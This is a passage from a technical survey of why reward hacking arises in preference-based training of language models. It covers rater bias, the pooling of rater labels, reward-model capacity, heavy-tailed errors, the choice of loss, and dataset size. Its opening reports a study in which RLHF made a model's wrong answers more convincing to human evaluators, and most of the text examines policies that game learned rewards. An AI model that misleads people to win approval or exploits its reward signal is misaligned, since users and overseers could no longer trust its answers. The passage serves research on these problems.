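*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests for a worse outcome, in which training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In the main task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. After the model was trained with PPO against a reward model based on general human preferences, the evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy had barely changed. They accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%.

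Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never received the story. When they supplied full stories to both models, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the learned reward rose. When they restored the cuts but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the learned reward rose.

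Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The original work's first author told them that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen all of it either. Even so, the dispute changes what the experiment is evidence for. A reward model without the story cannot score correctness, however many labels it is trained on, and can only reward arguments that sound right. That error is lasting, but it comes from information missing from the model's input and can arise even if the raters aren't gullible.

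People can be argued into mistakes. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human persuaders who argued for wrong answers reduced quiz takers' accuracy to 62.4%, 7.8 points below that of people answering alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced it further. However, the participants were answering questions, and nobody trained a reward model on their choices.

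### Many raters, one score

Even if no rater makes a mistake, combining their labels can produce a lasting error. How serious it is depends on how the raters differ. Liu and colleagues describe a common model in which each rater has a reliability k and chooses a over b with probability σ(k · (r(a) − r(b))). Suppose the true reward gap between two answers is 2, half the raters have a k of 1, and the other half choose at random. The better answer then wins 69% of the time, and minimizing the logistic loss gives a gap of 0.80, which is too small but still ranks the answers correctly.

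When raters' tastes differ, the learned order can be the reverse of the order by average value. Suppose 70% of raters value A above B by 1, and the other 30% value B above A by 4. A wins 52% of the comparisons, so all three losses put A first, although the raters' average value for B is higher by 0.5. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the score should measure. Liu and colleagues regard that choice as the central statistical problem, and the possible targets they list include the preferences of an average, a subgroup or an individual.

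More comparisons of the same kind can't show which situation produced the 52%, because nearly indifferent raters would produce it too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone don't identify a population's mixture of tastes, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts on 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models, with two raters from each group labelling every pair. The groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs but ranked the six models identically. That agreement was fragile, since the same perturbation would reorder a list of ten models with probability 0.86. For reward hacking, the disagreement about pairs matters more than the agreement about models, because optimization works on individual answers. Removing a few careless raters would not solve the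 problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that inconsistency varies continuously from rater to rater, with no separate group of bad ones.

Pooling can also produce preferences that no single score fits. Suppose one rater ranks three answers 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Each rater is consistent, yet in the pooled data answer 1 beats answer 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each two times in three. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle with these win rates. To match them, a Bradley-Terry model would need a reward gap of log 2, or 0.69, for each pair. These gaps add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but the gaps of any single score must add up to 0. The logistic and squared losses are lowest when all three answers get the same reward, while any rewards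 whose gaps don't exceed 1 minimize the hinge loss.

### Reward models that cannot tell answers apart

A reward model may also be too limited to distinguish the features that raters care about. Suppose it can detect an answer's length but not its correctness. In 80% of the comparisons the longer answer is the correct one, and raters choose the correct answer 90% of the time whatever its length. The longer answer then wins 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and minimizing the logistic loss gives it a reward 1.05 higher. The model therefore rewards length, even though the raters had no bias towards it and the data included many short correct answers. A policy can exploit this by writing long wrong answers.

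Missing factual knowledge is the same kind of limit. In the PRISM example, a reward model that hasn't learned who the South African president is can't score answers by whether they give the right name, so its scores have to depend on tone and length.

Dong and colleagues split the lasting part of the logistic loss exactly:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The excess is measured against a predictor that knows every pair's true win rate. It has two parts. The embedding loss comes from answers that the model's internal representation treats as identical, and the agreement cost arises because a single score cannot match the win rates between the answers the representation does distinguish. A richer representation lowers the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing cycles. In the three-answer cycle, a representation that confuses answers 1 and 3 has an embedding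 loss of 0.057 per comparison and no agreement cost. One that separates all three has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.057.

On three real preference datasets with two pretrained text encoders, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. A richer representation that keeps everything in the simpler one can reproduce every reward that was available before, so extra capacity alone cannot raise the lowest achievable total. An increase must come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or too few comparisons. The datasets measure fit to preferences, and the researchers didn't train a policy against the resulting rewards.

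### When the errors have heavy tails

How much damage an error does also depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty can limit the damage. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution under the reference policy. A tail is heavy if the chance of an error exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.

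Their construction makes answers above a high threshold more common, without changing the relative probabilities among the answers above it or among those below it. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x of 1 or more. In the table, the share of answers above the threshold is raised to one over the threshold's square root. For comparison, the last column gives the smallest KL divergence that produces the same gain if the chance is instead e^(−x), a light tail.

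| Threshold | Share above it, reference policy | Share above it, new policy | Gain in learned reward | KL divergence | Smallest KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 1% | 150 | 0.22 | 145 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.03 | 1,493 |

The learned reward grows without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero, because the policy has to give extreme answers less and less often. If the true reward has a light tail, the small divergence keeps its average near the reference policy's value. No choice of β prevents this. When the learned reward has a heavy tail, the constant Z in the closed-form solution for the best policy is infinite, so no best policy exists.

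Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Tests of two public reward models found mostly light tails. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model were close to a normal distribution. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare extreme scores. Strictly, the scores of a finite set of answers cannot have a heavy tail, so the theorem matters in practice only if the scores can get large enough to behave as if they had one.

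If real errors have light tails, the heavy-tail theorem doesn't explain ordinary reward hacking, and the reassuring result appears to rule it out. Kwa and colleagues suggest that independence fails, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They give an example of how little dependence this takes. True reward follows a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have errors that average zero with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. Among answers with a learned reward above 4, the mediocre ones outnumber the excellent ones by more than 500 to 1. As selection gets stronger, the average true reward approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range, instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues put this limit at 0, but their assumptions give 1.)

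None of these results depends on where the error comes from. Kwa and colleagues name both insufficient data and human bias as sources, so a heavy-tailed or dependent error could come from either.

### What simulated raters rule out

Defenders of the coverage view can point out that reward hacking does not require rater bias. Some experiments exclude rater bias by using one reward model as the true reward and the source of all the labels. Reward hacking still appears in them, as in the curves from Gao and colleagues that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces.

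The experiments don't remove every lasting error, however. In the language-model test by Zhu and colleagues, every reward model was smaller than the one that supplied its labels, so some of the failure could reflect limited capacity. Limited capacity can't explain the failure in Rashidinejad and Tian's bandit proofs, where the learner can represent the true reward exactly and still fails on an unlucky label.

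Experiments that use a single reward model as the true reward also cannot measure how much bias contributes to reward hacking in practice. The model's scores contain no conflicting preferences or preference cycles, and any bias in them becomes part of the true reward. If the model gives flattery higher scores, a policy that learns to flatter counts as an improvement.

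## Whether another loss reduces reward hacking on the same data

Policies trained on the same comparisons are subject to the same rater biases and gaps in coverage. If they differ only in their loss, any difference in reward hacking must come from the loss or from something that changes with it, such as how close it keeps the policy to the reference policy. The results of three studies of DPO-style training that make this comparison seem to conflict. Agarwal and colleagues find the squared loss far more stable than the logistic loss, Rafailov and colleagues find it somewhat better, and Tang and colleagues find almost no difference among six losses.

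### A bound that combines coverage and curvature

Agarwal and colleagues explain their result with a theorem that connects the explanation based on coverage with the explanation based on the loss. The theorem concerns a pair's log-ratio difference, which is the implicit reward gap divided by β.

The theorem measures how close a trained policy π comes to a target policy π*. Earlier work had shown that offline methods of this kind can't reach the best policy in general, so the target is more modest. It is the policy that gives every pair the log-ratio difference at which the average loss would be lowest with unlimited labels. With the logistic loss, and if Bradley-Terry holds, π* is the best KL-regularized policy for the true reward. The theorem makes five assumptions:

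- Boundedness: no log probability exceeds R/4 in size, under the reference policy or any policy that training could choose. Log-ratio differences therefore lie between −R and R.
- Realizability: π* is among the policies that training could choose.
- Proper loss: the best log-ratio difference for a pair depends only on the loss and the pair's win rate.
- Coverage: let δ(y) be log π(y) − log π*(y), shifted so that it averages zero over the responses in the data. For every policy that training could choose, the average of δ² over responses from π* is at most C times its average over the data.
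- Curvature: a policy's average loss exceeds that of π* by at least c/2 times the average squared deviation of its log-ratio differences from those of π*.

If training brings the average loss to within ε of that of π*, then, averaged over prompts,

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(C·ε/c) + (e^R/2) · C·ε/c

The proof first uses the curvature to show that a small excess loss implies a small reward error on the data. The error in a pair's log-ratio difference is δ(y) − δ(y′), and by the curvature its mean square is at most 2ε/c. Because the two responses are drawn independently from the same distribution, this mean square is twice the mean of δ², so the mean of δ² is at most ε/c.

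Coverage then carries the error over to the target policy. Over the responses that π* produces, the average of δ² is at most C·ε/c.

The last step converts reward errors into a difference between policies. Because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1,

KL(π* ‖ π) = log(average of exp(δ)) − average of δ

where both averages are over responses from π*. Agarwal and colleagues bound the two parts separately. For the first they use exp(x) ≤ 1 + x + (e^R/2) · x², which holds for every x up to R and is the source of the factor e^R.

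The printed theorem contains a small slip, since its first term lacks the factor C that appears in the lemma behind it. The slip is harmless. If one keeps the two parts together, the average of δ cancels and only the last term remains:

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ (e^R/2) · C·ε/c

Coverage and curvature therefore affect the bound in the same way. Data with four times the C loosen it as much as a loss with a quarter of the curvature.

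### How a flat loss hides an error

Suppose that 99% of people prefer one answer to another and that β is 1. The squared loss is lowest at a gap of 0.98, and gaps from 0.88 to 1.08 keep it within 0.01 of its minimum. The logistic loss is lowest at a gap of 4.6, and gaps from 3.4 to 6.4 keep it within 0.01 of its minimum. This range is wider because the logistic loss is much flatter near its minimum. Its curvature there is η(1 − η), where η is the win rate, which gives 0.24 for a win rate of 60% but only 0.01 for one of 99%. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere.

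More curvature does not help with an answer that nobody compared. In the example with two conflicting labels on y1 and y2, a policy can move probability to y3 without changing the loss. The error on the data is then zero, but the error under π* is positive if π* gives y3 any probability. No finite C satisfies the coverage assumption in that case, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any loss.

Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping and extra penalties as ways of shrinking the set of policies that training can choose. A smaller set can lower both R and C, because both must hold for every policy in it, but it may also exclude π*. An appendix to the conference version covers that case under a stricter curvature assumption. If the best available policy comes within ε′ of the lowest possible loss on every pair, the bound depends on ε + 2ε′ instead of ε, and more data reduces only ε.

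The squared loss usually can't match every win rate when Bradley-Terry holds, but the misfit can be small. For example, if three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and all pairs are equally common, the rewards that minimize the squared loss give a loss on each pair only 0.003 above the lowest possible.

### What the theorem does not settle

The theorem gives only an upper bound, so low curvature does not prove that a policy will fail. Comparing curvature between losses also requires accounting for their scale. Multiplying a loss by 1,000 multiplies both c and ε by 1,000, so the bound stays the same.

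The factor e^R makes the bound very loose for language models. If R were 5, every possible summary of a post would need a probability of at least e^(−5/4), or 29%, so a post could have at most three summaries. Realistic summaries have far lower probabilities, whichever loss trained the model, so R is much larger in practice and e^R is enormous. The theorem is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting how far a policy will drift.

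The target policy π* also depends on the loss and the raters. If raters prefer long answers for no good reason, π* is biased toward them, and a small KL divergence between the trained policy and π* means that the trained policy has that bias too. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the preference model behind the squared loss, in which win rates rise linearly with the reward difference, is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

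### A collapse after 2,000 steps

Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of short summaries. They trained a T5 language model with 770 million parameters, already fine-tuned on good summaries, using either the logistic or the squared loss. They ran each loss with and without the reference policy in the gap. Gemini 1.0 Ultra then compared the trained policy's summaries with the initial model's.

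Both logistic variants improved quickly, peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared variants improved similarly fast and peaked after a similar number of steps, but stayed near their peak. Removing the reference policy made the squared variants slightly but consistently worse.

During the collapse, the probabilities of both winning and losing summaries in the data fell steeply under the logistic loss. The losing summaries' probabilities fell faster, so the gap kept widening and the loss kept improving even as the model became less likely to produce the summaries that raters had judged. Under the squared loss, both probabilities fell much less.

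The next table gives the averages from the last training batch. The gap is the log-ratio difference times β, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Loss | Reference policy in gap | β | Log-ratio difference | Gap | Reported curvature | Curvature including β² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | yes | 0.1 | 73.2 | 7.3 | 0.00066 | 0.0000066 |
| Logistic | no | 0.1 | 72.9 | 7.3 | 0.00068 | 0.0000068 |
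| Squared | yes | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Squared | no | 0.5 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

A log-ratio difference of 73.2 means training shifted the odds between two summaries by a factor of about 6 × 10^31, compared with about 108 for the squared loss.

The reported curvatures appear to omit a factor of β². The theorem's c describes the loss's curvature with respect to the log-ratio difference, and the gap is β times that difference. Including the factor strengthens the intended point, because it raises the ratio between the two curvatures from about 3,000 to about 76,000.

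The table compares a β of 0.1 with one of 0.5, but this difference doesn't by itself explain why the logistic loss did worse. Agarwal and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for both losses. The logistic loss did best at 0.1, and the squared loss did about equally well at all three. A much larger β might still have prevented the collapse, but the experiment did not include one.

According to the conference version, Agarwal and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps with 32 comparisons in each, or 640,000 in total. If their data contained the 92,000 comparisons that other studies of TL;DR used, that is about seven passes, and results with the logistic loss peaked before the end of the first. Stopping after one pass would then have avoided most of the collapse. Every run had an additional KL penalty with a weight of 0.005, which didn't prevent the logistic variants from collapsing.

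The judge's instructions described a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries", so a policy that wrote longer summaries would lose even if people liked the extra detail. Length alone is unlikely to explain such a steep collapse, but it could have exaggerated the difference between the losses.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that limited coverage and falling probabilities are probably the main obstacles to offline training. Their experiment supports the claim about falling probabilities. It used only one dataset, so it doesn't show how the advantage of the squared loss changes with coverage, although the theorem implies that it should.

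### DPO, IPO and SLiC at three model sizes

Rafailov and colleagues tested more combinations of model size, loss and β, 63 in all, on the same kind of data. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO or SLiC and seven values of β. Each run made one pass through 92,000 comparisons. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

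With all three losses, the policy's win rate first rose and then declined as β fell and the policy moved further from the reference policy. In many runs with weak regularization, the win rate peaked a quarter of the way through the pass and fell from then on, while the KL divergence kept growing. By the peak, training had used only about 23,000 comparisons, each once, so the decline can't come from repeatedly training on the same label and widening its gap each time.

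IPO was less prone to reward hacking than DPO and SLiC, and it usually ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, IPO showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC performed alike. This is some evidence against the view that the main cause is DPO's logistic loss, which always favors a larger gap, because SLiC's hinge loss stops doing so once the gap reaches 1.

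SLiC may have failed because a gap of 1 still permits a large change in the policy at small β, or because its loss leaves unseen answers unconstrained. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since lowering β both loosens the limit on compared answers and lets the policy move further towards unseen ones.

Model size mattered at least as much as the loss. The smallest model reached much higher KL divergences at the same settings and began to deteriorate almost immediately under all three losses. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a different language model, Gemma2-2b, on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and found similar humps for DPO and SLiC.

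The humps follow a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to separately trained reward models. With d as the square root of the KL divergence,

quality = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. Quality peaks where log d equals a/b − 1. For the DPO-style methods, with win rates standing in for true quality, this formula has half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fits almost as well, so the fit is weak evidence that the two kinds of training fail for exactly the same reason.

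Rafailov and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training measurements predict which policy is better. Within each model size, neither the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs nor the loss value was clearly related to the win rate. Changing the loss function can therefore improve results on held-out comparisons without improving the policy, so ranking accuracy alone isn't enough to determine whether the change reduces reward hacking.

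They also added a length penalty to DPO. The hump remained and may even have become steeper, so longer summaries are not the only form of exploitation. When strong regularization kept policies closest to the reference policy, their implicit rewards depended more on length, perhaps because a policy that can change little learns the simplest feature first.

The differences among the losses in this study are uncertain. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so two runs can differ by several points by chance. The hump is more reliable because it recurs across losses, model sizes and values of β.

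### Six losses at their best settings

Tang and colleagues allowed a wider choice of β for each loss. They also worked with summaries, and they measured true quality with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. They compared the logistic, squared and hinge losses with three others from the classification literature. They trained each policy for 20,000 steps and evaluated it against a fixed opponent every 2,000 steps.

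With every loss, true quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The curves were similar and peaked at about the same height and divergence. The table shows that the best β differed between losses. Its third column gives f″(0)/|f′(0)|, the factor that converts a loss's β into the equivalent β for the squared loss near the reference policy.

| Loss | Formula | Factor near gap 0 | Slope at large gaps | Best β |
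|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (gap − 1)² | 1 | narrows the gap | about 1 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − gap)² | 1 | zero | about 1 |
| Exponential | exp(−gap) | 1 | widens it, ever more weakly | about 10 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−gap)) | 0.5 | widens it, ever more weakly | about 10 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(gap))² | 0.5 | widens it, ever more weakly | about 10 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − gap) | 0 | zero | about 10 |

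The values of β are approximate, and Tang and colleagues put the best β for the logistic loss near 1 in one passage and closer to 10 in another. Even so, the table shows that neither behaviour at large gaps nor behaviour near zero fully explains the differences in β. The hinge and truncated squared losses both have a slope of zero at large gaps but need different values of β. The exponential loss has the same factor near zero as the squared loss, but its best β is about ten times as high. The two losses that work with a small β both resist movement from the beginning and stop widening the gap at 1.

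The truncated squared loss does not pull a gap back towards the target once the gap exceeds 1, yet at large β it kept the KL divergence about as low as the ordinary squared loss did. That pull may therefore be unnecessary for keeping the divergence low.

At small β, the choice of loss made little difference to the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the offline penalty being only weakly related to the KL divergence when the policy is far from the reference policy. Where the two were still closely related, both varied by a factor of about 100, but the KL divergence was roughly ten times as large as the offline penalty. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference on the compared answers while moving much further from it in what it writes.

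In a second evaluation, PaLM-2 compared 2,000 summaries with those of a fixed opponent. The best β was between 0.1 and 1 for all the losses, which again performed about equally well. The best β evidently depends on the judge and the setting as well as the loss, so a value tuned in one study may be poor in another.

### Equal β, equal divergence or equal training time

The three studies are more consistent than they first appear, because each holds something different constant. The grid of Rafailov and colleagues allows a comparison of losses at the same β after one pass over the data, and IPO looks better there partly because it moves the policy less. Tang and colleagues compare the best result each loss achieves at a given KL divergence and find almost no difference. Agarwal and colleagues train with each loss for the same long period and find that the squared loss is much more stable.

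The earlier example, in which the bad response C wins its only comparison with the good response A, shows how much this choice matters. The reference policy's true reward is 0.333. In the table, logistic training stops when C's reward is 3 or 10 above A's. These figures come from the closed-form solution.

| Learned reward | β | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, C 1 above A | 1 | 0.19 | 0.230 |
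| Logistic loss, C 3 above A | 1 | 0.82 | 0.047 |
| Logistic loss, C 3 above A | 2.84 | 0.19 | 0.218 |
| Logistic loss, C 10 above A | 1 | 1.10 | 0.00005 |
| Logistic loss, C 10 above A | 8.5 | 0.19 | 0.195 |

At β = 1, the squared loss appears to prevent a severe failure. At equal KL divergence, most of its advantage disappears, and every policy is worse than the reference policy because each has wrongly learned that C is best. The remaining difference comes from the well-measured preference for A over B. Raising β to 8.5 limits the gap for C but also makes A only 1.12 times as likely as B, compared with 1.59 times under the squared loss.

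In practice, equal KL divergence is not always the right comparison. Tang and colleagues found the peaks using the judge of true quality, and took the 90th percentile of performance over training as an estimate of the best each β could do. Developers who can measure true quality during training can do the same, so the choice of loss hardly matters for them. Others have to choose β and a stopping point with less information. The squared loss gives them more room for error because performance stays near its peak for longer.

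The squared loss has finite targets, which helps explain this stability but doesn't guarantee a good policy. IPO still showed the hump in the smaller Pythia models.

### A hinge loss with an adjustable margin

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, test the hinge loss on larger models and general instructions instead of summaries. Their method starts from SimPO, the DPO variant without a reference policy, which compares average log probabilities per token:

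M = log π(winner)/length of winner − log π(loser)/length of loser

SimPO applies a logistic loss to β · (M − γ), where γ is a target margin. RePO instead uses max(0, γ − M), so a pair has full weight in training while M is below γ and no effect once M exceeds γ.

SimPO and RePO are closely related. SimPO weights each pair by σ(β · (γ − M)), apart from a constant factor. With β = 10 and γ = 0.4, the weight is 0.73 at M = 0.3, 0.27 at M = 0.5 and 0.02 at M = 0.8. As β increases, this curve approaches RePO's sudden cutoff. Wu and colleagues found that SimPO's performance improved and approached RePO's as they raised β from 1 to 10.

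The researchers' main comparison uses AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to varied instructions. The table shows length-corrected win rates in percent. They tuned each method separately. For the second Llama column, a different reward model ranked the answers in the training data.

| Method | Loss | Llama3 8B | Llama3 8B, new labels | Mistral 7B | Gemma2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
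| Before preference training | – | 24.0 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 48.7 |
| DPO | logistic | 40.2 | 48.2 | 20.3 | 70.4 |
| IPO | squared | 35.9 | 40.6 | 22.3 | 62.6 |
| SLiC-HF | hinge plus likelihood term | 26.9 | 33.9 | 24.1 | 65.1 |
| SimPO | logistic, no reference policy | 43.8 | 55.6 | 30.2 | 72.4 |
| RePO | hinge, no reference policy | 46.7 | 57.7 | 30.4 | 73.6 |

RePO has the highest score in every column, but its lead over SimPO is only 0.2 to 2.9 points. IPO does worse than DPO in three of the four columns, which is evidence against a general advantage for the squared loss. SLiC-HF also uses a hinge loss and does poorly in most settings, so the hinge alone cannot explain RePO's success. Unlike RePO, SLiC-HF does not average over length and has an additional likelihood term. The new labels raised the score of every preference-trained Llama model in the table by 5 to 12 points, more than most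 changes of loss did.

A more controlled test keeps DPO's reference policy and replaces only the logistic loss with the hinge loss. The win rate rose from 48.2% to 50.3% for Llama with the new labels and from 70.4% to 73.8% for Gemma. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, it rose from 35.2% to 38.2% for Llama and from 58.8% to 64.2% for Gemma. These gains in final quality after tuning could come from less reward hacking or from anything else that makes training more effective.

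Changing the margin gives better evidence about reward hacking. Wu and colleagues tried six values of the margin γ from 0 to 1. As γ increased, the average separation between winners and losers kept growing, but the win rate rose and then fell, so adding a hinge did not prevent the eventual decline in win rate.

This hump is closely related to the one that Rafailov and colleagues found. If z is the log-ratio difference, then max(0, γ − z) equals γ · max(0, 1 − z/γ), which is γ times the hinge loss with β = 1/γ. Widening the margin γ therefore has the same effect as lowering β, apart from the size of the training steps. RePO uses per-token averages in place of z, but γ has the same role. RePO has one fewer parameter than SimPO, but it still needs a well-chosen regularization strength.

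Averaging over length also makes the margin larger than it looks. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a margin of 0.4 per token is a difference of 80 in total log probability, so the hinge loss keeps widening the difference until the winner is about 5 × 10^34 times as likely as the loser.

At γ = 0.4, the share of pairs beyond the margin grew from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400 of 467. Wu and colleagues interpret this as useful filtering, in which the model stops training on pairs it already separates well. Narrowing the margin from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked better than keeping it close to either end of that range. The wide margin lets the model learn quickly at first, and the narrow one limits overfitting later.

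Their theoretical argument for the hinge is weaker. They prove that max(0, −M), suitably scaled, is the closest convex lower bound on a loss that counts wrongly ordered pairs, and they conclude that minimizing it preserves the best ranking. But that result applies to γ = 0 and counts a tie as correct, so a model that makes M equal to 0 for every pair has zero loss although it ranks nothing. With a positive margin and conflicting labels, minimizing the hinge can still give two answers the same reward when most people prefer one of them, as in the earlier example with P, Q and R.

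Wu and colleagues also combined the two losses in RePO++, which keeps the logistic weighting below the margin and stops at the margin. Used in DPO, RePO++ scored 50.8% for Llama and 71.8% for Gemma on AlpacaEval 2, while the plain hinge scored 50.3% and 73.8%. Both did better than ordinary DPO, which suggests that stopping at some finite separation helps and that the exact shape of the loss below that point matters less.

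### What carries over to separate reward models

All of these experiments change the loss used to train the policy itself. With a separately trained reward model, the loss affects only the scores, and developers set the strength of the KL penalty, β, separately. Any advantage the squared loss gets from stronger regularization should matter less in that case, because raising β has the same effect. Any advantage it gets from the relative size of the gaps should remain. In the table with A, B and C, the relative size of the gaps accounted for the difference between a true reward of 0.230 and one of 0.195 or 0.218 at equal KL divergence.

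A fair test would train several reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different loss, and then optimize the same starting policy against each. Using the same KL penalty coefficient β for all would favour the squared loss simply because its rewards are smaller. Plotting true reward against KL divergence avoids this problem.

The smoothing experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes close to testing whether another loss reduces reward hacking on the same data. Its results on summaries agree with the finding by Rafailov and colleagues that ranking accuracy doesn't reliably predict how good the resulting policy is. But the experiment used the logistic loss throughout, so it doesn't show whether a squared or hinge loss would help a separate reward model.

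## Whether better data reduce reward hacking under the same loss

Developers can also keep the loss and either collect more comparisons or choose different answers to compare. The two changes fix different errors. Guarantees for preference training often bound the shortfall in true reward by a coverage coefficient times the root-mean-square reward error on the data. More comparisons of the same kind reduce the error but don't change the coefficient.

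In the example with A, B, C and the never-compared D, suppose raters compare A with C 100 times instead of once. The reward model will then almost certainly rank A above C, and its estimate of the gap between their rewards will typically be off by only about 0.2. D's reward will be as arbitrary as before unless D shares features with the compared answers. If the reward model happens to give D a reward 5 higher than A's, the policy at β = 1 gives D 99% of the probability, slightly more than the 97% it gave D when a lucky label had raised C's reward.

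### A simulated rater that never errs

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set up the simulation that most later studies copy. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the true reward. It scored pairs of answers from the initial policy and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against them, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

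With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true reward followed these curves:

- best-of-n: true reward = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: true reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on results with n up to 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 5.9), then confirmed it with n up to 60,000 (about 10). Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO, IPO and SLiC.

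More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced its decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Because the simulated rater never made mistakes, the extra comparisons could not have helped by averaging out labeling errors, so they must have helped by showing the reward model more answers. In one check, Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons gave the same true reward as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. This supports the view that missing data are the cause. It also counts somewhat against blaming the logistic loss, since extra passes give training under that loss more time to widen the gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected answers.

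When every run used 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models also had a smaller b under reinforcement learning, while a barely changed. If a is 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. The same answers were missing from the data in all these runs, which suggests that model capacity caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether a larger network generalizes better to unseen answers or is simply better able to represent the preferences of a rater with 6 billion parameters.

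Like Kwa and colleagues, Gao and colleagues reason that independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline in true reward, because selecting for learned reward would then always raise true reward on average. If the noise and the true reward had equal variance, each extra point of learned reward would bring half a point of true reward. In the measurements, true reward eventually falls, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. They didn't test this explanation by labelling such answers.

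### Slow returns from a larger dataset

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable true reward grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

Their argument treats every answer's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. For any other answer, the data give no reason to expect more than the average reward, so a learner can gain only by choosing among the compared ones. The highest of m independent normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ · √(2 log m) in expectation. Together with a limit on the KL divergence, K, this gives

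gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. The bound holds for any method of learning from the comparisons, so no choice of loss can exceed it. If p is 1, the data limit the gain to 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and to 5.2σ with 300,000. Doubling the limit for 600 comparisons would take about a trillion.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 300 comparisons per prompt and enlarged the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts. They measured the peak true reward under best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern persisted when they sampled the rater's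 choices from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

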